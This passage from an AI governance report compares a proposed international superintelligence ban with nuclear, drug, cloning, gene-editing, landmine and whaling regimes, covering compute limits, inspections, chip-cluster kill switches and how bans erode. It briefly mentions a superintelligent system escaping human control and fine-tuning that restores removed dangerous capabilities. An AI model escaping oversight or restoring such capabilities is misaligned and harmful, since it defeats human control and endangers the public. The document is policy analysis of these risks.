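The institute would get an exception only if it persuaded the director-general that the project counted as medical technology and neither the United States nor China objected. Inspectors would then check that the training data described proteins. A model trained on almost nothing else would have little opportunity to learn to write software or plan an attack, so checking the data would give much better evidence of the model's safety than the institute's promise to use it for medicine.

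The run would take about 31 days on 1,000 H100 chips. It would use about 31,000 of the 365,000 chip-days those chips provide in a year, and the institute would have to account for the rest. Inspectors could also request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. If the institute secretly diverted 1 percent of the run's compute, it would have about 10²² FLOP, roughly the level at which approval becomes necessary. Scher and colleagues think that models trained with that much compute have so far been innocuous, so diverting 1 percent would matter less here than in a run a hundred times larger.

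Even if the model posed no risk of superintelligence, it might help someone design a toxin or a virus. A license would therefore have to require a separate biological safety test. Evo 2, a large DNA model released in 2025, was trained without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Outside researchers later trained it on human viruses and restored some of the missing ability.

The Single Convention exempts drugs with industrial uses from control only if manufacturers treat them so that nobody can in practice recover the harmful substance. Nobody has found a reliable way to make harmful capabilities similarly unrecoverable in an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

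### Copies instead of doses

The accounting used for drugs can work for chips and chip time, but it can't reveal how many copies of a model exist. A dose of morphine can be used only once, and if someone steals a box, the hospital's stock no longer matches its records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

Someone who has a copy can also change what the model does. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took software they used to design medicines and made it favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent requires chemicals and skill. But regulators who licensed the software based on its original purpose would have missed the danger.

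The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would forbid the largest changes, but a new use may require far less compute, or no training at all. Licenses for the more dangerous models would therefore have to cover their use as well as their training. An operator could keep the weights in a guarded data center and let approved users send requests over the internet. It could then refuse suspicious requests and withdraw access from users who broke the rules. Some clinics similarly supervise the use of methadone, an opioid used to treat addiction, by having patients take it in front of staff.

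Remote access could also reach poor countries more easily than morphine does, because a laboratory in Uganda would not need its own chips or an import certificate. But the laboratory would depend on a foreign operator that could see its requests and cut off its access.

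## Bans that exempt a few possessors, from nuclear weapons to joint AI projects

The drug treaties let any country obtain morphine for its hospitals, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to all other members. A ban on superintelligence could also have sanctioned possessors, meaning states or bodies allowed to hold what the ban denies to others.

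### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working and could punish violators without any country's veto. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with detailed controls later. It also refused to give up its veto.

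Each sequence required one side to trust the other first. Under Baruch's, inspectors would have entered the Soviet Union, which was secretly working on a bomb, while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that Soviet scientists had stopped. At the end of 1946, a UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

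### Five exempt states

Five countries had tested the bomb by the time governments negotiated the NPT. Article IX of the official text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This cutoff separates the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China from all other members.

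Under Article I, these five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires those members, but not the five, to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to share the technology. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

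This bargain is unequal. Countries that renounced the bomb have a precise duty, which inspectors check, while the five nuclear powers' promise to disarm has no deadline and no inspectors. Any of the five can also block an amendment. The other members had one source of pressure, which was that the treaty would expire after 25 years unless it was renewed. They gave that up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

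The NPT now has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, so having only nine nuclear-armed countries today is a considerable success. That success is only partly due to the treaty. West Germany and Japan, for example, could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their weapons programs.

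Disarmament has gone less well. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that the nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian. The peak was about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the cuts since then came from deals between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting the two arsenals expired in February 2026.

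### "Nuclear apartheid"

Indian officials have long called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". After India tested bombs in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, asked why nuclear deterrence should be good for the West but not for India. His argument exposes an inconsistency, but if every country acted on it, many more would have nuclear weapons. India faced no lasting penalty for staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it civilian technology anyway, which weakened one of the incentives to join.

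In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. It took effect in 2021 and now has more than 70 members, but no nuclear-armed country or NATO member has joined. On paper, the treaty removes the unfairness of the NPT, and it may add to the stigma against the weapons, though it has not yet eliminated any warheads.

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. They last succeeded in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence ruling out an Iranian bomb. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks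 on Iranian nuclear sites.

Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames the conference's failure on the practice of letting a single regional dispute decide the outcome, as also happened in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts part of the blame on the five exempt states, which resisted serious talks on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball's account supports this. The United States, Russia and China criticized one another's nuclear policies throughout the conference, yet all five exempt states, which share an interest in keeping their exemption, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

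The treaty remains in force, but the attacks on Iran weakened the case for accepting inspections. Although the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, a government that renounces a technology and admits inspectors expects some protection in return. Instead, an exempt state and a country outside the treaty bombed sites under inspection.

### A universal ban, a joint project or a closed group

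Governments could ban superintelligence for everyone, reserve it for one international project, or let a few leading states keep frontier AI and deny it to others. Miotti's 2023 treaty draft would ban superintelligence for everyone, but he also co-wrote *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid all other training runs above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would require cloud-computing companies to block them.

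The consortium would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and look for versions that people could understand and keep within limits. It would build more capable models only if these proved safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with a global compute cap so that its researchers would have no competitors to race against.

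*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposes another joint laboratory, along with measures to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting their ban. A joint project could therefore come after a universal ban instead of replacing it.

The closed group most resembles the NPT. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI, restrict its rivals' access to chips and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He has since called for a slower, coordinated pace. The mutual deterrence plan from Hendrycks and colleagues is a looser version because it would deny chips only to terrorists and small pariah states.

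| Design | Why powerful states might join | Why other states might comply | What would restrain the privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ban | They fear losing control of the technology, or losing the race | The powerful give it up too | Nobody may build it, and inspectors check everyone |
| Joint project | They share control and no longer have to race | They get a share of the benefits and some say in the work | Members watch one another inside the project |
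| Closed group | They keep their lead | They get access to AI products, or fear sanctions | Threats by other members of the group |

Each reason in the table has a weak point. A universal ban requires the leader to give up its lead, so the leader will accept one only if it fears superintelligence more than it wants it. Exempting a closed group requires much less of the leader, but gives the group's members no reason to slow down except fear of one another. Most of the danger remains, because an exempt country can lose control of a system as easily as a violator can.

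A joint project would remove the pressure to race, as long as no member believed it could do better alone. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific advances, perhaps including cures for diseases. Sharing this knowledge with another country would add little or no cost. They do not consider whether governments would accept the plan, though they suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national moratoriums.

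They do acknowledge that admitting more countries makes it harder to keep the work secure. Suppose each of *n* countries with full access has a 2 percent chance each year of leaking the project's models. If the leaks are independent, the chance of getting through ten years without one is

0.98¹⁰ⁿ.

The figure is 67 percent with two countries and less than 2 percent with twenty. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore open the moratorium to all countries but limit the most advanced work to selected researchers. The project might look much like a closed group to countries whose researchers were left out.

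The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with about 130,000 workers, has been cited as evidence that secrets can be kept. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A joint project can also leak to a country outside it. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan's bomb program. A stolen AI model would be more useful than stolen designs, since the thief would not have to build it.

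### The council in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would ban everyone from building superintelligence, and its training limits would apply to the United States and China as much as to anyone else. But only those two countries would at first sit on the council that runs the ban. The council would appoint the head of the treaty's technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions.

The council could also amend the treaty without a vote by the other members. Ordinary members have more power over amendments even under the NPT, where an amendment needs the support of a majority of all members and binds only the countries that ratify it. Two other rules in Scher and colleagues' draft favor the council's first members. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, including inspection results from other countries. Sales of chipmaking equipment,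 even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. India, for example, could not import the machines for an AI chip industry if either the United States or China objected.

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without these two countries, and that a small council can react quickly. They would restrict chipmaking equipment because a country could otherwise join, build chip plants and then leave. They also accept that the other permanent members of the Security Council, and rich countries generally, would join only if it served their interests. The agreement's council could admit more members to win them over. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips but is not in the United Nations, could do as it does with the NPT. It never joined that treaty as a separate state, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors.

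The United States and China would have strong reasons to watch each other, but little in the draft would stop them from loosening the rules together. They could raise the training limit or exempt a project of their own without asking the other members. A fairer rule would let the council tighten the limits by itself but require a large majority of members to relax them.

Either country might also break the ban alone. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could install switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. This would deter cheating better than a vote in the council, because the other country could act at once. But each country's main rival would have the power to disable much of its AI industry, and so would any hacker who gained access to the switches.

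### A lead that might be permanent

The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, and other countries could later deter the United States with much smaller arsenals. A lead in superintelligence might be harder to overcome, because the leader could use the superintelligence to develop every later weapon faster. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. In the first, a country might gain powerful new cyberweapons or drones while its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the second, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by finding its rivals' missile submarines and mobile launchers, or by building defenses that could stop their missiles.

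If rivals could still retaliate, an exemption might work much as it does under the NPT. A strategic monopoly isn't certain, because even a brilliant design for a missile shield has to be built and tested. Rivals might see the work and respond, or use slightly weaker AI to develop countermeasures. A lead would be permanent only if the leader could disarm its rivals before they caught up. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would make that possible, but a government that might lose its independence would be reckless to assume it wouldn't.

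This possibility also weakens any promise to share the benefits later. NPT members can leave with three months' notice, and some could then build a bomb, so the five exempt states have some reason to keep the others satisfied. Even so, the five have delayed disarmament for more than half a century. A country with a strategic monopoly would have no such reason to keep its promises. Other countries would therefore need shared control of the project's chips and models before the project succeeded.

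### Whether great powers need an exemption

Defenders of exemptions usually argue that great powers won't join a ban without them. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons that exempt nobody. But an exemption doesn't guarantee that a great power will join. France and China stayed out of the NPT until 1992, even though it exempted them from the start. Exemptions also aren't always necessary. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts nobody, though they needed chemical weapons less than nuclear ones.

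Whether a ban exempts anyone also depends on timing. The NPT exempted countries that already had the bomb, whereas no country has superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers, which governments agreed to before such weapons were in wide use. It exempts nobody, and all five of the NPT's nuclear-weapon states have joined. They gave up little, because armies had many other weapons. Governments expect far more from superintelligence, and the closer a government believes it is to building superintelligence, the more likely it is to demand an exemption.

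## Bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing

Governments have banned two lines of medical research, human reproductive cloning and heritable gene editing. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with the same genes as another person. Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to create a child, who can pass the change on. Of earlier prohibitions, these two are the most similar to a ban on superintelligence, because lawmakers were responding to what scientists might soon do rather than to an established trade.

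### From a sheep to a European treaty

In February 1997, news leaked that scientists near Edinburgh had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) describes how they removed the DNA from one sheep's egg, fused the egg with a cell from another sheep and gave it a jolt of electricity, after which it began to divide like a fertilized egg. They failed about 250 times before succeeding. Governments around the world rushed to ban human cloning, which nobody had yet tried.

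The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, the first binding treaty on cloning, opened for signature on 12 January 1998. It forbids any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical to another human being", on the ground that this would treat people as instruments and offend their dignity. Two people count as identical if they share the same genes in the cell nucleus. A DNA test could therefore show whether someone had broken the rule, but no comparable test exists for superintelligence.

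The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 24 countries that have ratified the protocol and nine, including France and Italy, that have only signed it. Britain and Germany have done neither, though both ban reproductive cloning under their own laws.

### How a wider ban cost the UN its treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. Almost every government agreed with that aim, but they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists clone an embryo, grow it for a few days and then destroy it by taking its stem cells. France and Germany banned research cloning at home but left it out of their proposal. *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, published by C-Fam, a group that wanted a total ban, quotes a German legal adviser who called the omission a "tactical consideration". He wanted to stop the scientists who were already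 trying to clone babies, and a debate over a total ban could take years.

The United States, Costa Rica, the Vatican and others wanted the treaty to ban both reproductive and research cloning. They thought destroying a cloned embryo was a grave wrong, which a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would seem to tolerate. Britain, China, Singapore and Belgium wanted to keep research cloning legal. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, about 40 countries supported the wider ban by the fall of 2002, enough to prevent a consensus. By September 2003 its supporters were probably a majority, but several of the countries where scientists wanted to do the research would not have joined a treaty on those terms.

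In November 2003 a committee of the General Assembly voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone debate on a cloning treaty for two years, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but in 2004 the committee gave up on a treaty and began work on a declaration.

The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The nonbinding declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Singapore's delegate said that governments still unanimously opposed reproductive cloning, but the negotiators had not turned that agreement into a binding ban. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against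 the declaration because it lacked consensus.

An AI treaty could fail in the same way if its sponsors also sought limits on chips, medium-sized training runs and research, because more governments might accept a ban on superintelligence alone. But a narrow ban works better for cloning than it would for AI. Producing a cloned baby requires placing the embryo in a woman's uterus, so a law can forbid that step without restricting the laboratory work. A training run has no similar final step to forbid, because the dangerous system may already exist when the run ends.

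### He Jiankui's experiment

Heritable editing became practical after 2012, when scientists showed that CRISPR, a molecular tool adapted from bacteria, could cut DNA at a chosen place. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, 70 outright and five with possible exceptions. Three countries had unclear policies, and the other 28 had none. No country clearly permitted heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. The survey counted guidelines as policies, though they can be much weaker than laws.

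China's 2003 ethical guidelines on embryo research, for example, forbade heritable editing but set no specific penalty. He Jiankui, a scientist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* notes that doctors already had ways to prevent fathers from passing on HIV, so the editing exposed the girls to unknown risks for little medical benefit.

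*MIT Technology Review* exposed the experiment on 25 November 2018, before He Jiankui was ready to present it, after finding the trial in a Chinese registry. He announced the births the same day in online videos and defended his work that week at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had made them public.

More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so, and He's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practicing medicine without a license. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one colleague received two years and the other a suspended sentence of eighteen months. A third edited child had been born by the time of the verdict.

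China then passed laws that directly address heritable editing and cloning. In 2020, it added an article to its civil code and made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025, *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*). Under national guidelines issued in 2024, any clinical research on heritable editing is considered irresponsible for now.

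Scientists disagreed about how firm their own rule against heritable editing should be. In 2019 a group that included two pioneers of CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called for a moratorium. An international commission set up by scientific academies instead published recommendations in 2020 on how clinical use might eventually proceed. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research made its rule more provisional by moving heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", while China's law became stricter.

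### The companies that want to edit embryos

In May 2025 three organizations that represent developers of gene and cell therapies asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable gene editing. Their members mostly edit cells that patients can't pass on to their children. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that heritable editing is unsafe and that there is no compelling medical need for it. The three groups want stronger laws, no academic or financial rewards for unauthorized work, and limits on access to equipment and materials. They also have a business reason, since another scandal could damage public trust in the therapies their members sell.

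They repeated the call that November because companies had begun to promote heritable editing, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three startups, Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another company, Origin Genomics.

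Origin is testing gene editors on stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited diseases, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie says she wants only to prevent disease and will move slowly. She hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop a rule that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress has put the rule in its spending bills since 2015 and must keep renewing it for it to stay in force. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, told NPR that Origin was giving people false hope and might make a mistake that set the field back.

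The technical barrier to heritable gene editing is getting lower, though significant obstacles remain. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which can make an embryo lose a whole chromosome. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing, which changes one letter of DNA at a time, on human embryos. Amander Clark, a biologist in Los Angeles who was not involved in the studies, said she had considered editing embryos "a non-starter" six years earlier but now thought it could become possible.

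Demand could also grow. According to Undark, one of Preventive's founders estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, while gene therapies for patients routinely cost millions. If American law does not change, a company could offer the procedure in a country with looser rules.

### What held researchers back

| Restraint | Reproductive cloning | Heritable editing |
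|---|---|---|
| Law | Weak to moderate: many countries have never banned it | Moderate to strong: at least 75 countries forbid it, but it did not stop He |
| Professional norms | Strong: no serious laboratory has tried | Strong but weakening: scientists condemned He, though some now favor eventual use |
| Funding rules | Weak: limits on public money leave private money free | Weak: startups have their own investors |
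| Technical difficulty | Strong: most cloned embryos fail | Strong at first, now falling |
| Weak demand | Strong: few people want a clone | Moderate: most couples at risk can screen their embryos instead |

Law alone can't explain why nobody is known to have cloned a person. Greely recalls several people and groups who said they would, including a religious group, the Raëlians. The FDA stopped work at the Raëlians' laboratory in West Virginia, so the group moved to the Bahamas and claimed, without proof, to have produced 14 clones by 2004. Scientists cloned human embryos in 2013 and monkeys in 2018, yet Greely knew of no new attempt to clone a baby. This puzzled him because the laws had barely changed and some people, such as grieving parents and vain billionaires, might still want clones.

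Weak demand and technical difficulty probably explain most of why no one is known to have cloned a person. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Will "common sense" keep us from making human clones?*, Lovell-Badge says that nobody has suggested a good reason to do it. The Chinese team that cloned monkeys from fetal cells needed about 80 embryos for two live births. When it used cells from adult monkeys, the two babies soon died. Anyone trying to copy a living adult would have to recruit dozens of women for pregnancies that would mostly fail. Research cloning also lost much of its purpose after 2006, when scientists learned to turn ordinary cells into something like embryonic stem cells, so fewer laboratories had reason to practice the technique.

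For heritable editing, law and professional norms mattered more. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov publicly proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Zou and colleagues report that he had not gone ahead because the authorities had not approved it. Origin's effort to change American law also suggests that the law is holding it back.

### Whether AI researchers could show the same restraint

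Supporters of limits on AI have used these cases to argue that restraint is possible. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and a footnote listed human cloning and heritable editing among them. This argument is a response to the claim that someone will inevitably build whatever can be built. In the case of cloning, there is still no credible report of a cloned child thirteen years after scientists cloned a human embryo.

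But no major AI company paused in response to the letter, and profit is one reason. Preventive raised about $30 million. The four largest builders of data centers planned to spend that much every 22 minutes in 2026. Fertility clinics and gene therapy companies make money without heritable editing, and the gene therapy industry asked for a moratorium on it.

Cloning and heritable gene editing differ even more from superintelligence in their military value. A cloned or edited child would take about twenty years to grow up and would give an army no obvious advantage, so no government needed to fear that a rival would produce one first. Britain could forbid reproductive cloning regardless of what China was doing. The United States and China are each unlikely to forbid superintelligence development without considering what the other is doing.

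A ban on superintelligence development would be easier to enforce than a ban on heritable gene editing in one respect, because fewer groups are able to do the work. He Jiankui needed only a small team, ordinary laboratory supplies and the help of a fertility clinic, and thousands of clinics around the world have similar equipment. Only a few companies have enough chips for a frontier training run, at least until better methods reduce the number required.

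Professional consensus is much weaker in AI than in biology. Almost all biologists agreed that He Jiankui had acted wrongly, and even Tie accepts that safety must come first. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous and whether anyone should stop building it. Biologists also depend on universities, journals and medical licensing boards, which can punish those who break the rules. An AI company can pay its own researchers, keep their results secret and ignore outsiders' disapproval.

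A norm among AI researchers against building superintelligence could still make a secret project harder to staff. Biologists formed a similar norm against human cloning and heritable gene editing without a global treaty, which was easier because companies and investors did not yet depend on the work. Many companies and investors already depend on frontier AI, so a norm would be harder to form there.

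The norm also did not have to be perfect in biology. He may have harmed three children, and their descendants could inherit the altered genes, but the experiment did not endanger everyone else. If one researcher a decade broke the rule, roughly the known record for heritable editing so far, most people would still call the ban a success. With violations at that average rate, the chance of getting through thirty years without one would be

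*e*⁻³ ≈ 5 percent.

China could punish He Jiankui after the births and still prevent others from copying him. If a single superintelligent system permanently escaped human control, people might be unable to punish its makers or prevent a second attempt.

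## How prohibitions erode

Nadelmann's five stages describe how a prohibition forms but not how it declines. Since he wrote, governments have weakened several bans by leaving a treaty, rejoining it with an exception, breaking it openly or exploiting an exemption already in the treaty.

### Leaving a treaty

The NPT lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985. It gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste, then suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It expelled the inspectors and announced on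 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a comparison of how treaties end. The UN Security Council imposed heavy sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. No other country has left the NPT, so the rest of the regime held, but North Korea kept its weapons.

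The landmine treaty lost five members within two months. In March 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave because their security had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined, according to Semafor's *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat* (2025). Finland followed in April. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started a six-month notice period. The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December, and MAG, a charity that clears mines, expected Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

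All five had joined between 2003 and 2012, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian think tank. Rutherford observed in 1999 that most countries that signed the treaty gave up nothing they needed for their defense. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the five no longer thought this was true of them. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news service, argues that they left mainly to show resolve, since mines would add little to their defenses and might harm their own citizens more than they would harm an invader.

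At a meeting in Geneva that December, the remaining members expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, called too weak. The members were firmer with Ukraine, which had declared in July that it was suspending the treaty. They rejected the suspension because, as Abramson explains, the treaty has no provision for it and does not let a country leave during a war. Ukraine has produced and used mines anyway, including 3D-printed ones and others dropped by drones, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

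The treaty still has 162 members, and three countries joined while the five were leaving, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). But the ban is getting weaker in practice. *The National* reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. The United States, which never joined, decided in December 2025 to let its forces use mines anywhere in the world.

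### Bolivia's exception for coca leaf

The Single Convention of 1961 gave its members 25 years to end coca chewing, an ancient custom in the Andes. Evo Morales, a former leader of coca growers, became president of Bolivia in 2006, and in 2009 his government asked to delete that requirement. The United States and more than a dozen other countries objected, which blocked the change.

A country can make a reservation, a declaration that a clause will not bind it, only when it joins. Bolivia therefore left the convention on 1 January 2012 and applied to rejoin with a reservation allowing people to grow, sell and chew coca leaf in the country. A third of the members, about sixty, could have blocked the reservation by objecting within a year. Fifteen objected, including the United States, Britain and Russia, and Bolivia rejoined in January 2013.

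The INCB had warned that this method would undermine the whole drug control system if other countries copied it. Other countries have not copied it, and Bolivia still bans cocaine. The damage was small because the exception covered only a mild traditional use of one plant.

### Legal cannabis in Uruguay and Canada

Uruguay and Canada stayed in the same convention but broke its rule limiting cannabis to medical and scientific use. Uruguay's Senate approved a regulated cannabis market on 10 December 2013, and pharmacies began sales in July 2017. Canada's Cannabis Act took effect on 17 October 2018. Before the act took effect, Canada's foreign minister admitted that it would contradict the convention's rule. Uruguay argued that its market served the convention's deeper aim of protecting health.

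The INCB condemned both laws, but no government imposed sanctions. Banks applied more effective pressure in Uruguay. They closed the accounts of pharmacies that sold cannabis, because the banks feared losing their business with American banks, which must obey federal drug law. The American government was in no position to lead a campaign against either country, because voters in Colorado and Washington had legalized cannabis in 2012 and federal officials had mostly let the states proceed.

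Germany legalized cannabis possession and nonprofit growing clubs in 2024. The treaty's ban on cannabis is therefore eroding among its own members, while the bans on heroin and cocaine have held.

### Whaling under objection and in the name of science

The whaling convention gives members two ways around its ban. A member that objects to a decision within 90 days is not bound by it, and any member may issue permits to kill whales for research. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium and resumed commercial hunting in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. In 1987, Japan began killing whales in the Antarctic under research permits and selling the meat.

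Australia sued, and on 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's Antarctic whaling program was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan skipped one season, redesigned the program and returned to the Antarctic with a quota of 333 whales.

In September 2018 the whaling commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow commercial hunting again. That December Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. It left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. Australia said it was extremely disappointed, but no country imposed sanctions. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and its commercial quota for 2020 was 383 whales, down from the roughly 600 a year it had been taking for research. The moratorium still binds most countries. Commercial hunters now kill at most about a thousand whales a year, compared with more than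 70,000 at the peak in the 1960s.

### Caulkins on how bans end

These cases all became public disputes, which can make prohibition look less successful than it is. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, looks at a much wider range of bans, including those on gambling, sex work, fireworks and unpasteurized milk. He finds that bans loosen in at least five ways: legislatures change the law, voters change it in a referendum, courts strike it down, officials lack the means to enforce it, or officials stop caring.

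He rejects the common belief that prohibitions almost always fail. The United States forbids the sale of certain lawn mowers without a switch that stops the blade when the user lets go, and no criminal gangs sell the banned kind. Fireworks bans seem to have reduced eye injuries without creating an illegal market nearly as large as the one for cannabis. Like Nadelmann, he thinks the American ban on alcohol probably reduced drinking, and he adds that it may not have increased violence overall.

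Illegal markets also don't always lead to violence. He cites an estimate that counterfeit and pirated goods made up as much as 3.3 percent of world trade in 2016, yet that trade involves little violence. He adds that thousands of individuals and small groups supply most illegal drugs, and that even most drug markets are fairly peaceful.

Caulkins chose his examples to disprove generalizations, so they can't show what share of bans succeed. Many of the successful bans also left people an easy substitute, such as a safer lawn mower. A government seeking an advantage over its rivals has no such substitute for superintelligence. His evidence on violence is reassuring about street crime, but any violence resulting from a ban on superintelligence is more likely to be between states, such as one bombing another's data centers.

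All five of his ways of loosening a ban could apply to a US ban on superintelligence. A court might rule, for example, that limits on publishing AI research violate freedom of speech. A president who disliked the ban could leave the law in place and tell prosecutors not to enforce it, much as federal officials have done with cannabis.

### What would weaken a superintelligence ban first

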